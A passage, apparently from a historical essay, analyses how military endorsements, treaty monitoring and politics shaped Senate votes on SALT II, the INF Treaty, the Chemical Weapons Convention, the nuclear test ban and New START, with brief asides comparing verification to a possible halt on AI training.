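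Part of the replacement plan depended on Turkey. The United States wanted to fly U-2 reconnaissance planes there, high enough to pick up signals from Soviet tests. In September 1979 Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit told the American ambassador that Turkey would not allow the flights if the Soviets opposed them. The ambassador's report, *Telegram From the Embassy in Turkey to the Department of State*, adds that even better ground stations in Turkey could not pick up what the United States needed. He feared the two governments were "back to square one". An official on Carter's staff asked why the Soviets, if they really wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, would frighten the Turks out of helping.

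### What the Senate Intelligence Committee found

On 1 August, in an unclassified letter that the CIA (1979) later released, Turner gave Frank Church, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, the overall judgement he had avoided giving in April. He wrote that the agencies could monitor most provisions well enough to be confident that the Soviets could not gain "a substantial strategic advantage through cheating". For the few provisions they could not monitor so well, he expected the Soviets to decide that cheating was not worth the risk, a prediction about Soviet motives that satellites and antennas could do little to support.

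The Senate Intelligence Committee did its own study and published its conclusions in October as *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1979). It found that the agencies could monitor most of the numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence. Monitoring the limits on weapons' characteristics was "a far more difficult task", but the agencies could monitor most of these with high to moderate confidence and a few provisions with only low confidence.

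A declassified paper released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, describes the same pattern in arms control generally. Analysts can count launchers more easily than they can identify the type of warhead each one carries. The paper's author thought this tempted negotiators to limit whatever they could verify, even when other things mattered more for stability.

The committee warned that its grades described only how uncertain the monitoring was, not whether the uncertainty mattered militarily. A provision graded "low" might be trivial, while one graded "high-moderate" might leave room for dangerous cheating. Senators still needed the chiefs, or somebody like them, to judge which uncertainties were militarily important.

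It also recalled two surprises from SALT I, the 1972 agreement that SALT II was to replace. The Soviets had fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into slightly enlarged silos, which got around a safeguard the Americans thought they had obtained. They had also given a submarine missile a longer range than the agencies expected. In both cases American negotiators had relied on a wrong forecast of what the Soviets would build, so better monitoring of existing weapons would not have helped them much.

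The committee found that, on balance, SALT II would make Soviet forces easier to monitor, because without a treaty the Soviets would be free to conceal whatever they liked. In its statement of 5 October, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the White House said the findings justified its own conclusion that the treaty was adequately verifiable, though the committee's published findings had not reached that conclusion.

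### The chiefs' price

The chiefs had reached their position before the signing. In a secret memorandum to Brown, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) wrote that SALT II would not serve the national interest unless the negotiators cleared up several ambiguities. They called access to unencrypted telemetry "an irreducible requirement". They also disliked that the treaty left alone more than 300 very large Soviet missiles and the Backfire bomber, which they believed could reach the United States. If those points were resolved well, they were willing to describe the treaty as "a modest but useful framework". They asked Brown to pass the memorandum to Carter, but Brown apparently decided not to.

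SALT II required the Joint Chiefs to give up little. Their chairman, General David Jones, testified in July that the specific limits on American forces were "quite nominal". *SALT II and U.S. Strategic Safeguards* (Jones 1979), an article adapted from that testimony, lists the weapons the treaty still allowed the United States: a new land-based missile, newer submarine missiles, and cruise missiles launched from air, ground and sea. The Soviets would have to dismantle or convert more than 250 older weapons and could put no more than ten warheads on each of their largest missiles.

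In return, the chiefs wanted money for new weapons. Jones said it was "absolutely essential" for the country to accept that the treaty would require a series of programmes to modernize its strategic forces, starting with the MX, a mobile missile with ten warheads. He feared the treaty would become a "tranquilizer" for the public, much as the chiefs of 1963 had feared euphoria. He also had a grievance that they did not. The chiefs had endorsed SALT I in 1972 on the assurance that certain programmes would follow, and Jones said the country had not heeded their advice. He thought SALT II might be a net loss without a commitment to modernization this time.

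Jones's endorsement was therefore conditional, and the press reported it that way. The Michigan Daily's *Military chiefs not completely satisfied with treaty* (1979) led with his remark that none of the chiefs was "totally at ease" with all of the treaty. He called it adequately verifiable only provided that the United States improved its monitoring, challenged doubtful Soviet behavior and modernized its own forces. Supporters and opponents could both quote him. A senator who wanted a larger defense budget could cite Jones as a reason to withhold his vote until Carter proposed one.

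### Why the Senate never voted on SALT II

By late summer the argument about monitoring was fading. Aviation Week & Space Technology's *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* reported that Glenn now agreed with the chiefs that the treaty was a modest but useful step. It also reported that Barry Goldwater, the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, had gone through the committee's 14-volume study and concluded that the United States could verify the treaty, though he still meant to vote against it.

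Other opponents cared more about the balance of forces. *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel* (Kaiser, 1979) describes critics on the Armed Services Committee pressing Brown about provisions that seemed to favor the Soviets. Henry Jackson, a member of that committee, had written the 1972 resolution demanding equal forces in any later treaty, so better listening posts would not have satisfied him.

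Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay consideration of the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. Neither the chiefs' assessment nor the agencies' had changed. The invasion made senators and voters less willing to trust the Soviet Union, and estimates of how well the agencies could monitor missile tests had little bearing on that trust.

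It is uncertain whether the Senate would have approved SALT II if the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan. Goldwater's position suggests that some senators would have voted no whatever the agencies said. But Carter needed nearly every undecided senator, and the loss of the monitoring posts in Iran had given them a respectable reason to wait. He spent months answering them, and may have lost his chance of a vote before December as a result.

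### Why a ban can be easier to monitor than a ceiling

President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The most important of these was the Soviet SS-20, which was mobile, carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe.

Under a ceiling, inspectors who see a missile have learned very little, because the other side is allowed to have some. They must count all the missiles to find a violation. Under a ban, a single missile in the wrong place is a violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviets hide 100 missiles and that the United States has a 5 percent chance of spotting any given one in a year. If the sightings are independent, the chance of spotting at least one is

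$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.05)^{100} \approx 0.994$$

So under a ban, the United States would almost certainly detect the cheating within the year. But if a treaty allowed 600 missiles and the Soviets had 700, the United States would expect to see about 35 of them, compared with 30 if the Soviets were obeying the limit, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

This advantage depends on the agencies occasionally spotting a hidden missile by chance. If the chance of spotting each one is one in a thousand, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 falls to about 10 percent. Critics of the INF Treaty thought the real odds were closer to these, since a mobile missile can be hidden under any large roof.

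Paul Nitze, who had led the early INF negotiations, discussed hidden missiles in a December 1987 speech. The CIA kept a copy among the papers for its deputy director's testimony, filed as *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring Resources* (CIA, 1988). Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide some missiles, but he argued that they could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, and that a hidden force would lose its military value without those things. A ceiling offers no such protection, because a country can test and train openly with its permitted missiles and so keep the extra ones ready too. Nitze concluded that the next treaty, which would limit long-range missiles without banning them, would need more inspection than the INF Treaty.

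The INF Treaty also let inspectors onto Soviet territory, which SALT II had not. They could count the missiles, watch the Soviets destroy them, and later return to the former bases at short notice. Time reported that the treaty allowed up to 20 surprise inspections a year for the first three years. American inspectors would monitor what came out of the plant where the Soviets had assembled the SS-20. The treaty did not let them search anywhere they liked. Nitze said that only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, but the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on American soil.

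The ban was harder to monitor near its range limit than well inside it. A Soviet battlefield missile with a range of 300 kilometers remained legal, while one with a range of 500 was not. A newspaper critic, whose article is in the same CIA file, asked how the West would know if the Soviets extended the shorter-range missile's reach but never tested it at full distance. A halt on AI training above a set level would also be harder to monitor near that level. Much later, the United States and Russia quarreled over a Russian cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) records that in December 2017, on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, Washington announced diplomatic, military and economic measures in response.

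### The dispute over the SS-20 count

A ban makes new missiles conspicuous, but it does not reveal how many already existed. The Soviets declared 650 SS-20s. If they had more, they could have destroyed the declared ones in front of the inspectors and kept the rest.

American agencies did not agree on the number. The most detailed account comes from a New York City Tribune report of February 1988, which relied on unnamed sources and which the CIA clipped for its file:

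| Source of the figure | SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
| Soviet declaration | 650 |
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550 to 600 |
| CIA and State Department, after the declaration | 700 |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, majority view | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000 to 1,200 |

The estimates differed largely because the Pentagon, according to the Tribune, had always assumed that the Soviets had at least one spare missile for each launcher, plus 200 to 300 in storage. Spare missiles do not need their own launchers, so analysts who could count launchers still had to guess the number of missiles. The first estimate from the CIA and the State Department was lower than the Soviet figure. A government planning to cheat would have had little reason to declare more missiles than those two agencies thought it had, unless it feared that Washington believed the Pentagon's higher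 estimate.

The Tribune's sources said Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his number, with Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, present. One source said someone warned the general that he might endanger the treaty. He reportedly refused because he had seen no new intelligence to justify a change. These are anonymous claims in a newspaper hostile to the treaty, so they deserve some caution, but the disagreement itself was real and other papers reported it.

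Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, charged that the Soviets were already hiding between 165 and 300 missiles. He also demanded the verification report that the law required and asked the committee not to finish its hearings until the report arrived. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci answered with Paul Nitze's argument that the Soviets could not test missiles from a secret cache, so the cache would soon lose its military value. Caspar Weinberger, Carlucci's predecessor, said he did not know whether the Soviets had 200 extra missiles, but he still supported the INF Treaty.

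Their argument holds up fairly well for a long confrontation. It is weaker for the first year or two, when a missile recently taken out of service would probably still work and its crew would still remember how to fire it. But the Soviets had thousands of permitted long-range warheads and could aim some of them at the same European targets. A few hundred hidden SS-20s would have been a serious breach of the treaty but would have added little to what the Soviets could already do.

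### Crowe's testimony and the vote

Crowe told the Senate that the chiefs found the treaty "militarily sufficient and adequately verifiable", and that it did not affect NATO's basic strategy. His endorsement was much warmer than Jones's had been in 1979, partly because of the treaty's terms. Senate staff estimated that it would remove 1,667 Soviet warheads and 429 American ones from front-line service.

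The best-known military critic was Bernard Rogers, a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces for eight years. In an article that the CIA excerpted in *SS-20 Production Estimate* (CIA, 1988), a briefing file for its testimony, he argued that the treaty would harm NATO even if the Soviets obeyed it. NATO's conventional forces could fight for less than two weeks, he wrote, so NATO depended on the threat to strike Soviet territory with nuclear weapons from Europe. The treaty would remove the new American missiles that made that threat believable and leave NATO relying on aging bombers. His successor, General John Galvin, told senators that he could carry out his mission without those missiles, though he wanted stronger conventional forces.

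Rogers had a reasonable point about deterrence, but he had retired, and the officers still in command publicly disagreed with him. Time counted no more than a dozen senators against the treaty as the hearings opened, and reported that even the hard-liners did not expect to defeat it. Some hard-liners were using the hearings to argue for stricter verification in the next treaty. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a prominent conservative who had doubts about the treaty, thought rejecting it would do more harm in Europe than the treaty itself could. The Senate approved it on 27 May 1988, with opponents 28 votes short of the number needed to block it.

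### How much monitoring explains

Doubts about monitoring do not seem to have decided these votes. In 1979 Turner and Brown at least agreed on the facts about the Iranian posts. In 1988 the agencies disagreed by several hundred missiles about the size of the SS-20 force the Soviets were supposed to destroy, yet 93 senators voted for the INF Treaty.

Monitoring still explains part of the difference between the two treaties' outcomes. Nitze and Carlucci could concede that monitoring was uncertain because a ban and on-site inspection made hidden missiles less useful. Brown had no equally simple answer in 1979, when SALT II required his analysts to detect a 5 percent change in a missile they could no longer observe as well. But the INF Treaty's design itself resulted from better relations. Gorbachev's government let American inspectors watch it cut up missiles, whereas Brezhnev's had been encrypting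 data from its missile tests.

Reagan was also a far more convincing advocate for a treaty with Moscow than Carter. He had reported Soviet violations of earlier agreements to Congress six times in four years, so senators could hardly accuse him of being soft on the Soviets. He had already put new American missiles in Europe, and the Soviets were giving up more than the United States was. Carter asked the Senate to accept a treaty that left the largest Soviet missiles in place, while his own military chiefs warned that the United States was falling behind.

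The war in Afghanistan probably affected the timing more than any of this did. The Soviet invasion ended the SALT II debate within days, although less than three months earlier the Senate Intelligence Committee had reported fairly favorably on monitoring. Soviet troops began to leave on 15 May 1988, twelve days before the Senate voted on the INF Treaty.

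## The chemical weapons treaty of 1997 and the nuclear test ban of 1999: the same endorsement, opposite votes

In the late 1990s the chiefs endorsed two treaties open to every country, and the Senate approved only one. On 24 April 1997 it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits countries from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. On 13 October 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty had allowed.

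Much the same people were in charge both times. Bill Clinton was president, William Cohen was defense secretary, Trent Lott led the Republican majority in the Senate, and Jesse Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Intelligence officials admitted in both debates that they might miss some cheating. With so much held constant, the two votes are a fairly good test of what an endorsement is worth, but several other things did differ:

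| | Chemical weapons, 1997 | Nuclear test ban, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate vote | 74 to 26 | 48 to 51 |
| Republicans in favor | 29 | 4 |
| Serving chiefs | In favor | In favor, with six safeguards |
| Former defense secretaries against | 4 | 6 |
| US practice before the vote | Destroying its stockpile, by law | No tests since 1992, by moratorium |
| Senate hearings | 13, over three Congresses | Three days |
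| Could take effect without the United States | Yes | No |

### Weapons the Pentagon had already given up

The United States decided to destroy its chemical weapons before there was a treaty to sign. The Los Angeles Times' *Cohen, Albright Lobby for Chemical Arms Pact* traces the decision to a 1985 law that required the Defense Department to destroy its entire stockpile by 2004. At the time, the Pentagon still planned to develop a new generation of chemical weapons, and it did not drop that plan until 1991.

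American negotiators changed their position at about the same time. They had wanted the United States to keep 500 metric tons of chemical agents as a deterrent until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). President George H. W. Bush dropped that demand in 1991, partly because he concluded that other countries would never accept it. The Gulf War also influenced him. Iraq had chemical munitions but did not use them against American troops, apparently because Washington had threatened unspecified harsher military action. The final treaty lets a country keep one ton of the most dangerous agents for permitted purposes such as research on protection, far too little to threaten retaliation with chemical weapons.

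General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could therefore present the treaty as requiring the military to give up almost nothing. In a statement on 17 April 1997 (*DoD News Briefing*, 1997), he said that the chiefs had supported it since 1991 because they had always concluded that it would make American troops safer. The country was already destroying its own chemical weapons, and the treaty would make other members do the same under inspection. He thought that deterring a chemical attack required good protective equipment and the ability to retaliate overwhelmingly, and that the United States had both. When a reporter asked whether retaliation might include nuclear weapons, he answered that the United States did not rule out anything it had.

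William Crowe, who had chaired the chiefs when they endorsed the INF Treaty, wrote in *A Pact Critical to the Nation's Security* that officers judging such an agreement first ask what they would have to give up, and for the chemical weapons treaty the answer was nothing. The chiefs of 1963 and 1979 had wanted new spending to make up for what a treaty made them give up. Shalikashvili asked for no new weapons in return for his support, and promised only that the armed forces would keep improving their chemical defenses and their intelligence.

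### What the agencies could not detect

The intelligence agencies were much more pessimistic about monitoring than the chiefs were about the treaty. In an August 1993 National Intelligence Estimate, they called their ability to monitor the treaty "severely limited" and expected it to stay so for the rest of the decade. A witness quoted the estimate in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The treaty's main tool against secret production was the challenge inspection, in which international inspectors visit an undeclared site. The agencies thought a determined country could defeat such inspections by using the delays and access limits the treaty allowed.

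They gave three reasons for their pessimism, which the Senate Intelligence Committee repeated in its public report. The treaty would cover a very large number of chemical plants, most of them had legitimate commercial uses, and most prohibited work was easy to hide or disguise. R. James Woolsey, Clinton's first CIA director, told senators in June 1994 that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, "especially on a small scale". George Tenet, the acting director in 1997, said the agencies' ability to monitor the treaty was probably "still not very good".

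Even so, Woolsey urged the Senate to approve the treaty. Deseret News' *Top Spies, Soldiers Want Chemical Arms Ban OK'd* reported that he and Shalikashvili argued against waiting, even though the CIA had found Russia's data on its stockpile incomplete and contradictory, and a Russian scientist had warned that his country was still developing new nerve agents. Woolsey would rather argue with Russia about its data under a treaty than have no treaty. The official who ran arms control work for the CIA director called the treaty "a net plus". American analysts had to watch foreign chemical weapons whether or not the United States joined, and the treaty would give them declarations and inspection reports to compare with their own information.

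Both sides drew evidence from the UN inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War, which were more intrusive than anything in the treaty. Lieutenant Colonel Karen Jansen, who had led an inspection team there, wrote that trained inspectors could easily tell when something was wrong. They had caught Iraq hiding machinery for making chemical bomb casings in a sugar factory. The agencies stressed that even these inspectors were unlikely ever to learn how much poison Iraq had made. Both views can be true, since inspectors can prove cheating without learning its full extent.

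Senators then argued about how much undetected chemical agent would matter. Opponents proposed a condition that would have barred the president from ratifying the treaty until he could certify high confidence in detecting, within a year, the illegal production or storage of a single metric ton. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1997), a treaty supporter called this a "killer condition" because no president could make that certification. The condition kept the usual test for effective verification but set the militarily significant amount at one ton.

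Shalikashvili thought that amount much too low. He testified that one ton might have a real political effect, especially in a terrorist attack on unprotected people. But Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against each other without changing the course of their war, and Pentagon studies found that an enemy would need several hundred to a thousand tons to seriously disrupt American supply lines. An army also needs munitions to carry the poison, places to handle it and troops trained to use it. The agencies might notice any of these. Paul Nitze had made the same argument about hidden missiles when he defended the INF Treaty.

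His figures applied to a war against the United States. The Senate Intelligence Committee had thought in 1994 that 100 tons or less might be enough for a country fighting only its neighbors. The committee was also unimpressed by official assurances that a programme as large as the Soviet Union's would be difficult to hide. The Soviet stockpile had held at least 40,000 tons, while most cheating scenarios involved making no more than 100 to 1,000 tons a year. The agencies could therefore miss a quantity that mattered greatly to a cheating country's neighbors. But joining the treaty would leave American forces no worse off, because they were giving up their own chemical weapons anyway.

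Porter Goss, a former intelligence officer who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, agreed that the chemical weapons treaty would provide useful data, but he feared that monitoring it would take money and analysts away from the search for terrorists. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult had released sarin, a nerve agent it had made in secret, in the Tokyo subway. Goss's objection had some force, because groups like that do not sign treaties and can carry out an attack with very small amounts of poison.

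### The former secretaries and the 28 conditions

Helms opened his final round of hearings on 8 April 1997 with three former defense secretaries who opposed the treaty: James Schlesinger, Donald Rumsfeld and Caspar Weinberger. A fourth, Dick Cheney, sent a letter. Helms added that more than 50 generals, admirals and former senior officials agreed with them (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). Clinton pointed out that he had the support of three former defense secretaries, Harold Brown, Elliot Richardson and William Perry, and of every chairman of the Joint Chiefs from the previous two decades (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997).

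Cheney argued that the countries most likely to obey the treaty would never threaten the United States, while the dangerous ones would cheat. Schlesinger doubted that anyone would punish the cheaters. Iraq had gassed its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s in violation of an earlier agreement, in front of cameras, and the world had done almost nothing. He asked whether governments would do more about secret manufacture, when the evidence would be far more ambiguous. Crowe replied that nobody opposes laws against murder just because murderers will ignore them. He expected the treaty's trade restrictions to make chemical weapons harder, though not impossible, for dangerous countries to obtain.

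The former secretaries also had narrower complaints, on which Clinton could offer concessions. His administration negotiated for a month with Lott and Helms over 33 proposed conditions and accepted 28 of them. Schlesinger wanted assurance that American forces could still use tear gas, and one condition protected that. Cheney feared that two of the treaty's articles, on defensive assistance and trade in chemicals, would oblige members to share technology with Iran. Other conditions kept American export controls in place and limited help for countries like Iran to medical aid. The conditions also required a search warrant for challenge inspections at American sites and barred chemical samples from leaving the country. The Congressional Record also lists a cap of $25 million a year on the American contribution to the treaty's costs.

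None of this made secret production easier to detect. The one condition that addressed detection, the one-ton rule, was among the five that Clinton refused. Two others would have made the United States wait for Russia, or for countries such as North Korea and Libya, to ratify first. The Senate voted on the five separately and removed them all.

The conditions changed votes. Chuck Hagel, a new Republican senator and wounded Vietnam veteran, told the Senate that he would have voted against the treaty as Clinton first submitted it (Congressional Record, 1997). On the morning of the vote, only 11 Republicans had announced their support, and Clinton needed 22 if all 45 Democrats voted yes. According to *Lott Announces His Support of CWC* (1997), a report by the US Information Agency, Clinton then sent Lott a letter promising to withdraw from the treaty if other members used its provisions to justify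 actions that endangered American security. Lott called this an "ironclad commitment" and announced that he would vote yes, although he thought the country would be only "marginally better off" with the treaty. Senators had also spent more than two hours that morning hearing intelligence assessments in a closed session. In the end, 29 Republicans voted yes.

### The test ban and its six safeguards

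Clinton signed the test ban in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and the treaty would make that moratorium a permanent obligation. General Henry Shelton, who had succeeded Shalikashvili as chairman, testified on 6 October 1999 that the chiefs supported the treaty "with the safeguards package", as Medalia records.

Clinton had announced the package in 1995, adapting the list that the chiefs had drawn up in 1963. It again promised modern laboratories, better monitoring and readiness to resume testing. But the most important promise in 1963 had been vigorous underground testing, which the new treaty would ban, so Clinton offered the Stockpile Stewardship Program instead. Its scientists would use experiments, X-ray images of mock warheads and supercomputers to judge whether aging weapons would still work. If the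 secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a vital type of weapon as safe and reliable, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test.

The chiefs were thus accepting a substitute for the nuclear testing their predecessors had kept. Senator Arlen Specter, one of the few Republicans who supported the treaty, asked Shelton whether serving under Clinton had colored his judgement. Shelton answered that these were his honest views, and that he could retire rather than state views he did not hold. Specter recounted the exchange in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (1999). Cohen's position was more awkward because he had opposed a test ban as a Republican senator. He testified that several developments since then had changed his mind.

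Monitoring was again imperfect. The CIA could not determine whether Russia was secretly conducting very small nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* (1999) reports Clinton's answer that such tests were hard to detect with or without a treaty, but that the treaty would add 321 monitoring stations worldwide and a right to request on-site inspections. The agencies had said something similar about the chemical treaty. Cohen and Shelton added that tests small enough to go undetected would not be militarily significant, the opposite of what the chiefs had believed in April 1963.

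### The laboratory directors

Three national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, looked after the American nuclear arsenal. Their directors could tell senators whether the weapons would still work after decades without a test, which neither the chiefs nor the intelligence agencies knew at first hand. The chemical treaty had required no such witnesses, because nobody needed to keep American chemical weapons working.

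John Browne, Bruce Tarter and Paul Robinson testified on 7 October, the day after Shelton. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, who appeared with them, was confident in the stewardship programme, which cost $4.5 billion a year. The directors were more cautious, saying that the country was heading into "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee success. When Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the programme and the Senate adopted the six safeguards. In a joint statement the next day, they said they were confident that a "fully supported and sustained" programme could maintain the deterrent without testing.

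Both sides could quote their testimony. Schlesinger had told senators the day before that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline without tests, that the stewardship programme was ten years from fully working, and that the treaty had no end date. A senator who believed him could take "uncharted waters" as agreement. Physics World's *US rejects nuclear test ban treaty* (1999) reported that the Senate had ignored the directors' advice, which makes that advice sound firmer than it was. The directors also had a financial interest, because their support depended on money their laboratories would spend, much as AI companies would have an interest in any advice they gave about a halt. But a scientist with no such interest could have said the same thing in 1999, because the programme was still being built and nobody knew how well it would work.

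On 5 October, before Shelton or the directors had testified, John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told Republican senators at a lunch that the record was adequate to justify a vote against the treaty. Specter later asked him whether it would also justify a vote in favor, and Warner agreed that it would.

### The retired officials who changed sides

When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee met on 7 October, Helms listed former officials who opposed the test ban, and the committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000) includes his list. Six former defense secretaries had signed a letter against it: the four who had opposed the chemical treaty, along with Frank Carlucci and Melvin Laird. Four former directors of central intelligence opposed the test ban, including Woolsey and John Deutch, both Clinton appointees. So did two former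 chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Thomas Moorer and General John Vessey.

Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, replied with his own list, which included Shelton, four former chairmen (Shalikashvili, Colin Powell, Crowe and David Jones) and 32 physicists with Nobel prizes. It also included General Bernard Rogers, the best-known military critic of the INF Treaty, so some of these officers were judging each treaty separately.

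Schlesinger, Rumsfeld, Weinberger and Cheney opposed both treaties, so their views cannot explain why the votes differed. But Vessey, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs in the 1980s, and Woolsey backed the chemical treaty but opposed the test ban. Woolsey had recommended the chemical treaty even though he told the Senate that he could not reliably detect small violations of it. To vote no in 1997, a doubtful Republican had to reject the view of every chairman in twenty years, but in 1999 former chairmen were divided over the test ban.

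### Twelve days

Helms had refused for almost two years to hold hearings on the test ban, because he wanted the Senate to deal first with changes to the missile defense treaty and with the Kyoto climate agreement. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking him to act. In September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until the treaty reached the floor.

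Lott, confident that he already had the votes to defeat the treaty, then surprised the Democrats by offering a quick vote. Refusing would probably have meant waiting until 2001, and on 1 October they reluctantly accepted. The agreement allowed 18 hours of debate and one amendment from each party's leaders, with a vote on 12 October. Clinton's spokesman compared this schedule with that of the INF Treaty, which had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor.

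Within days both parties' leaders were trying to call off the vote. Lott was willing if Clinton asked for a delay and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton asked, eventually in writing, but would not make the promise. On 12 October Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, pledged not to seek a vote before 2001 except in extraordinary circumstances, and Lott tentatively agreed. But changing the schedule required the consent of all 100 senators, and Helms and a few other conservatives refused. On 13 October the Democrats tried a procedural motion that needed only a majority, but lost 55 to 45. The Senate voted on the treaty later that day, and it fell 19 votes short.

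Helms had said he had no problem with the safeguards, and the Senate had added them to the resolution of ratification without opposition. Safeguards had helped win over Everett Dirksen and other doubtful senators in 1963, but in 1999 the opponents accepted the safeguards and then voted against the treaty.

### Why the votes differed

Crowe's question about what the military would give up is useful but not simple to answer, because in 1999 the United States was neither testing nuclear weapons nor making chemical ones. Warner said after the vote that there was "no technical urgency" to test again, according to the government's International Information Programs. George W. Bush, then running for president, opposed the treaty but supported the moratorium. Opponents of the test ban wanted to keep the option of testing in case the weapons deteriorated and computers could not show whether they still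 worked, while hardly anyone in the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of making nerve gas.

That difference also explains why weak monitoring did less harm to the chemical treaty's chances in the Senate. If another country secretly made chemical weapons, the United States lost nothing by having joined, because it would have destroyed its own anyway. But if Russia secretly tested small warheads while the United States obeyed a permanent ban, the treaty itself might put the United States at a disadvantage. The serving chiefs saw this risk too and judged it acceptable, but retired officials and many senators valued the ability to test more highly than the chiefs did.

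The retired officials probably served mainly to confirm opposition that already existed. The letter from the six former secretaries reached the Senate on 6 October, but Lott had been confident of winning before 1 October. Some of the officials may have lobbied senators privately before then, but their public letters and testimony came too late to account for most of the votes against the treaty.

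The same dates suggest that more hearings in October would not have saved the test ban. Clinton complained that many Republicans had committed themselves before hearing a single witness. Time to bargain might have mattered more than time to study. The chemical treaty had been before the Senate for more than three years, with 13 hearings according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Hagel's speech shows that the conditions negotiated for that treaty won votes, but the 1999 agreement left almost no room for such conditions. Even bargaining might not have been enough. On 12 October, 62 senators signed a letter saying they preferred to delay the vote. If all of them had later supported the treaty, it would still have been five votes short.

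Clinton's preferred explanation for the 1999 vote was partisanship. The House of Representatives had impeached him in December 1998 for perjury and obstruction of justice, and the Senate had acquitted him eight months before it voted on the test ban. In 1997 Lott had accepted the chemical treaty partly because of Clinton's written promise. Republicans who had just voted to remove Clinton from office presumably put less trust in such a promise in 1999. This is an inference from the timing, and Lott denied that partisanship had played any part. Specter did see a "partisan overhang", but he was worried about the 2000 election.

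The parties' history with each treaty may have mattered as much as the impeachment. Ronald Reagan had committed the country to giving up chemical weapons, and Bush's administration had signed the treaty. Bush, Gerald Ford and Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president in 1996, all asked the Senate to approve it. The test ban was Clinton's own treaty, though Specter quoted Dwight Eisenhower to link it to an earlier Republican president. Party loyalty probably helps explain why only 4 Republicans voted for the test ban when 29 had voted for the chemical treaty, but it cannot explain why Woolsey and Deutch opposed it.

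A no vote also had very different consequences for the two treaties. The chemical treaty was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, five days after the vote, with or without the United States. Outside it, American chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions that the United States had helped design, and Crowe cited an industry estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars in lost sales. The test ban could not take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, had ratified it. Rejecting it angered allies, but it did not hurt American industry and it kept the treaty from binding any other country.

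None of these differences alone can account for a swing of 26 votes. Opponents had a serious argument, that the United States should keep the option of testing, and respected former officials made it. Shelton's endorsement did not overcome that argument, or the party loyalty and schedule that made it very hard for Clinton to win over doubtful Republicans one by one, as he had in 1997.

The laboratories did not lose funding when the Senate rejected the test ban. The safeguards never took effect, because they were part of the rejected resolution, but Congress paid for the stewardship programme anyway. That money was meant to make up for losing the right to resume testing, which the treaty's opponents had preserved. Medalia puts the total for the laboratories' weapons work and related activities at $68.9 billion from 1996 to 2008, slightly more than presidents had requested.

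## New START in 2010: endorsement, a disputed intelligence estimate and money for modernization

President Barack Obama and Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Both countries had seven years to meet these limits. The treaty replaced the first START treaty, which had expired in December 2009 along with its inspections. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, and has not approved a major arms control treaty since.

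According to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, few people had expected a fight over a treaty backed by the military, America's allies and nearly every former Republican secretary of state. Retired officials were less divided than in 1999. James Schlesinger, who had opposed the chemical weapons treaty and the test ban, told Congress that it was "obligatory for the United States to ratify." Yet the 26 votes against New START were a lot by past standards. Carl Levin, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, counted ten earlier arms agreements with Moscow that the Senate had approved. Only one, apparently the 1963 test ban, had drawn more than six votes against.

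### How the chiefs shaped the treaty

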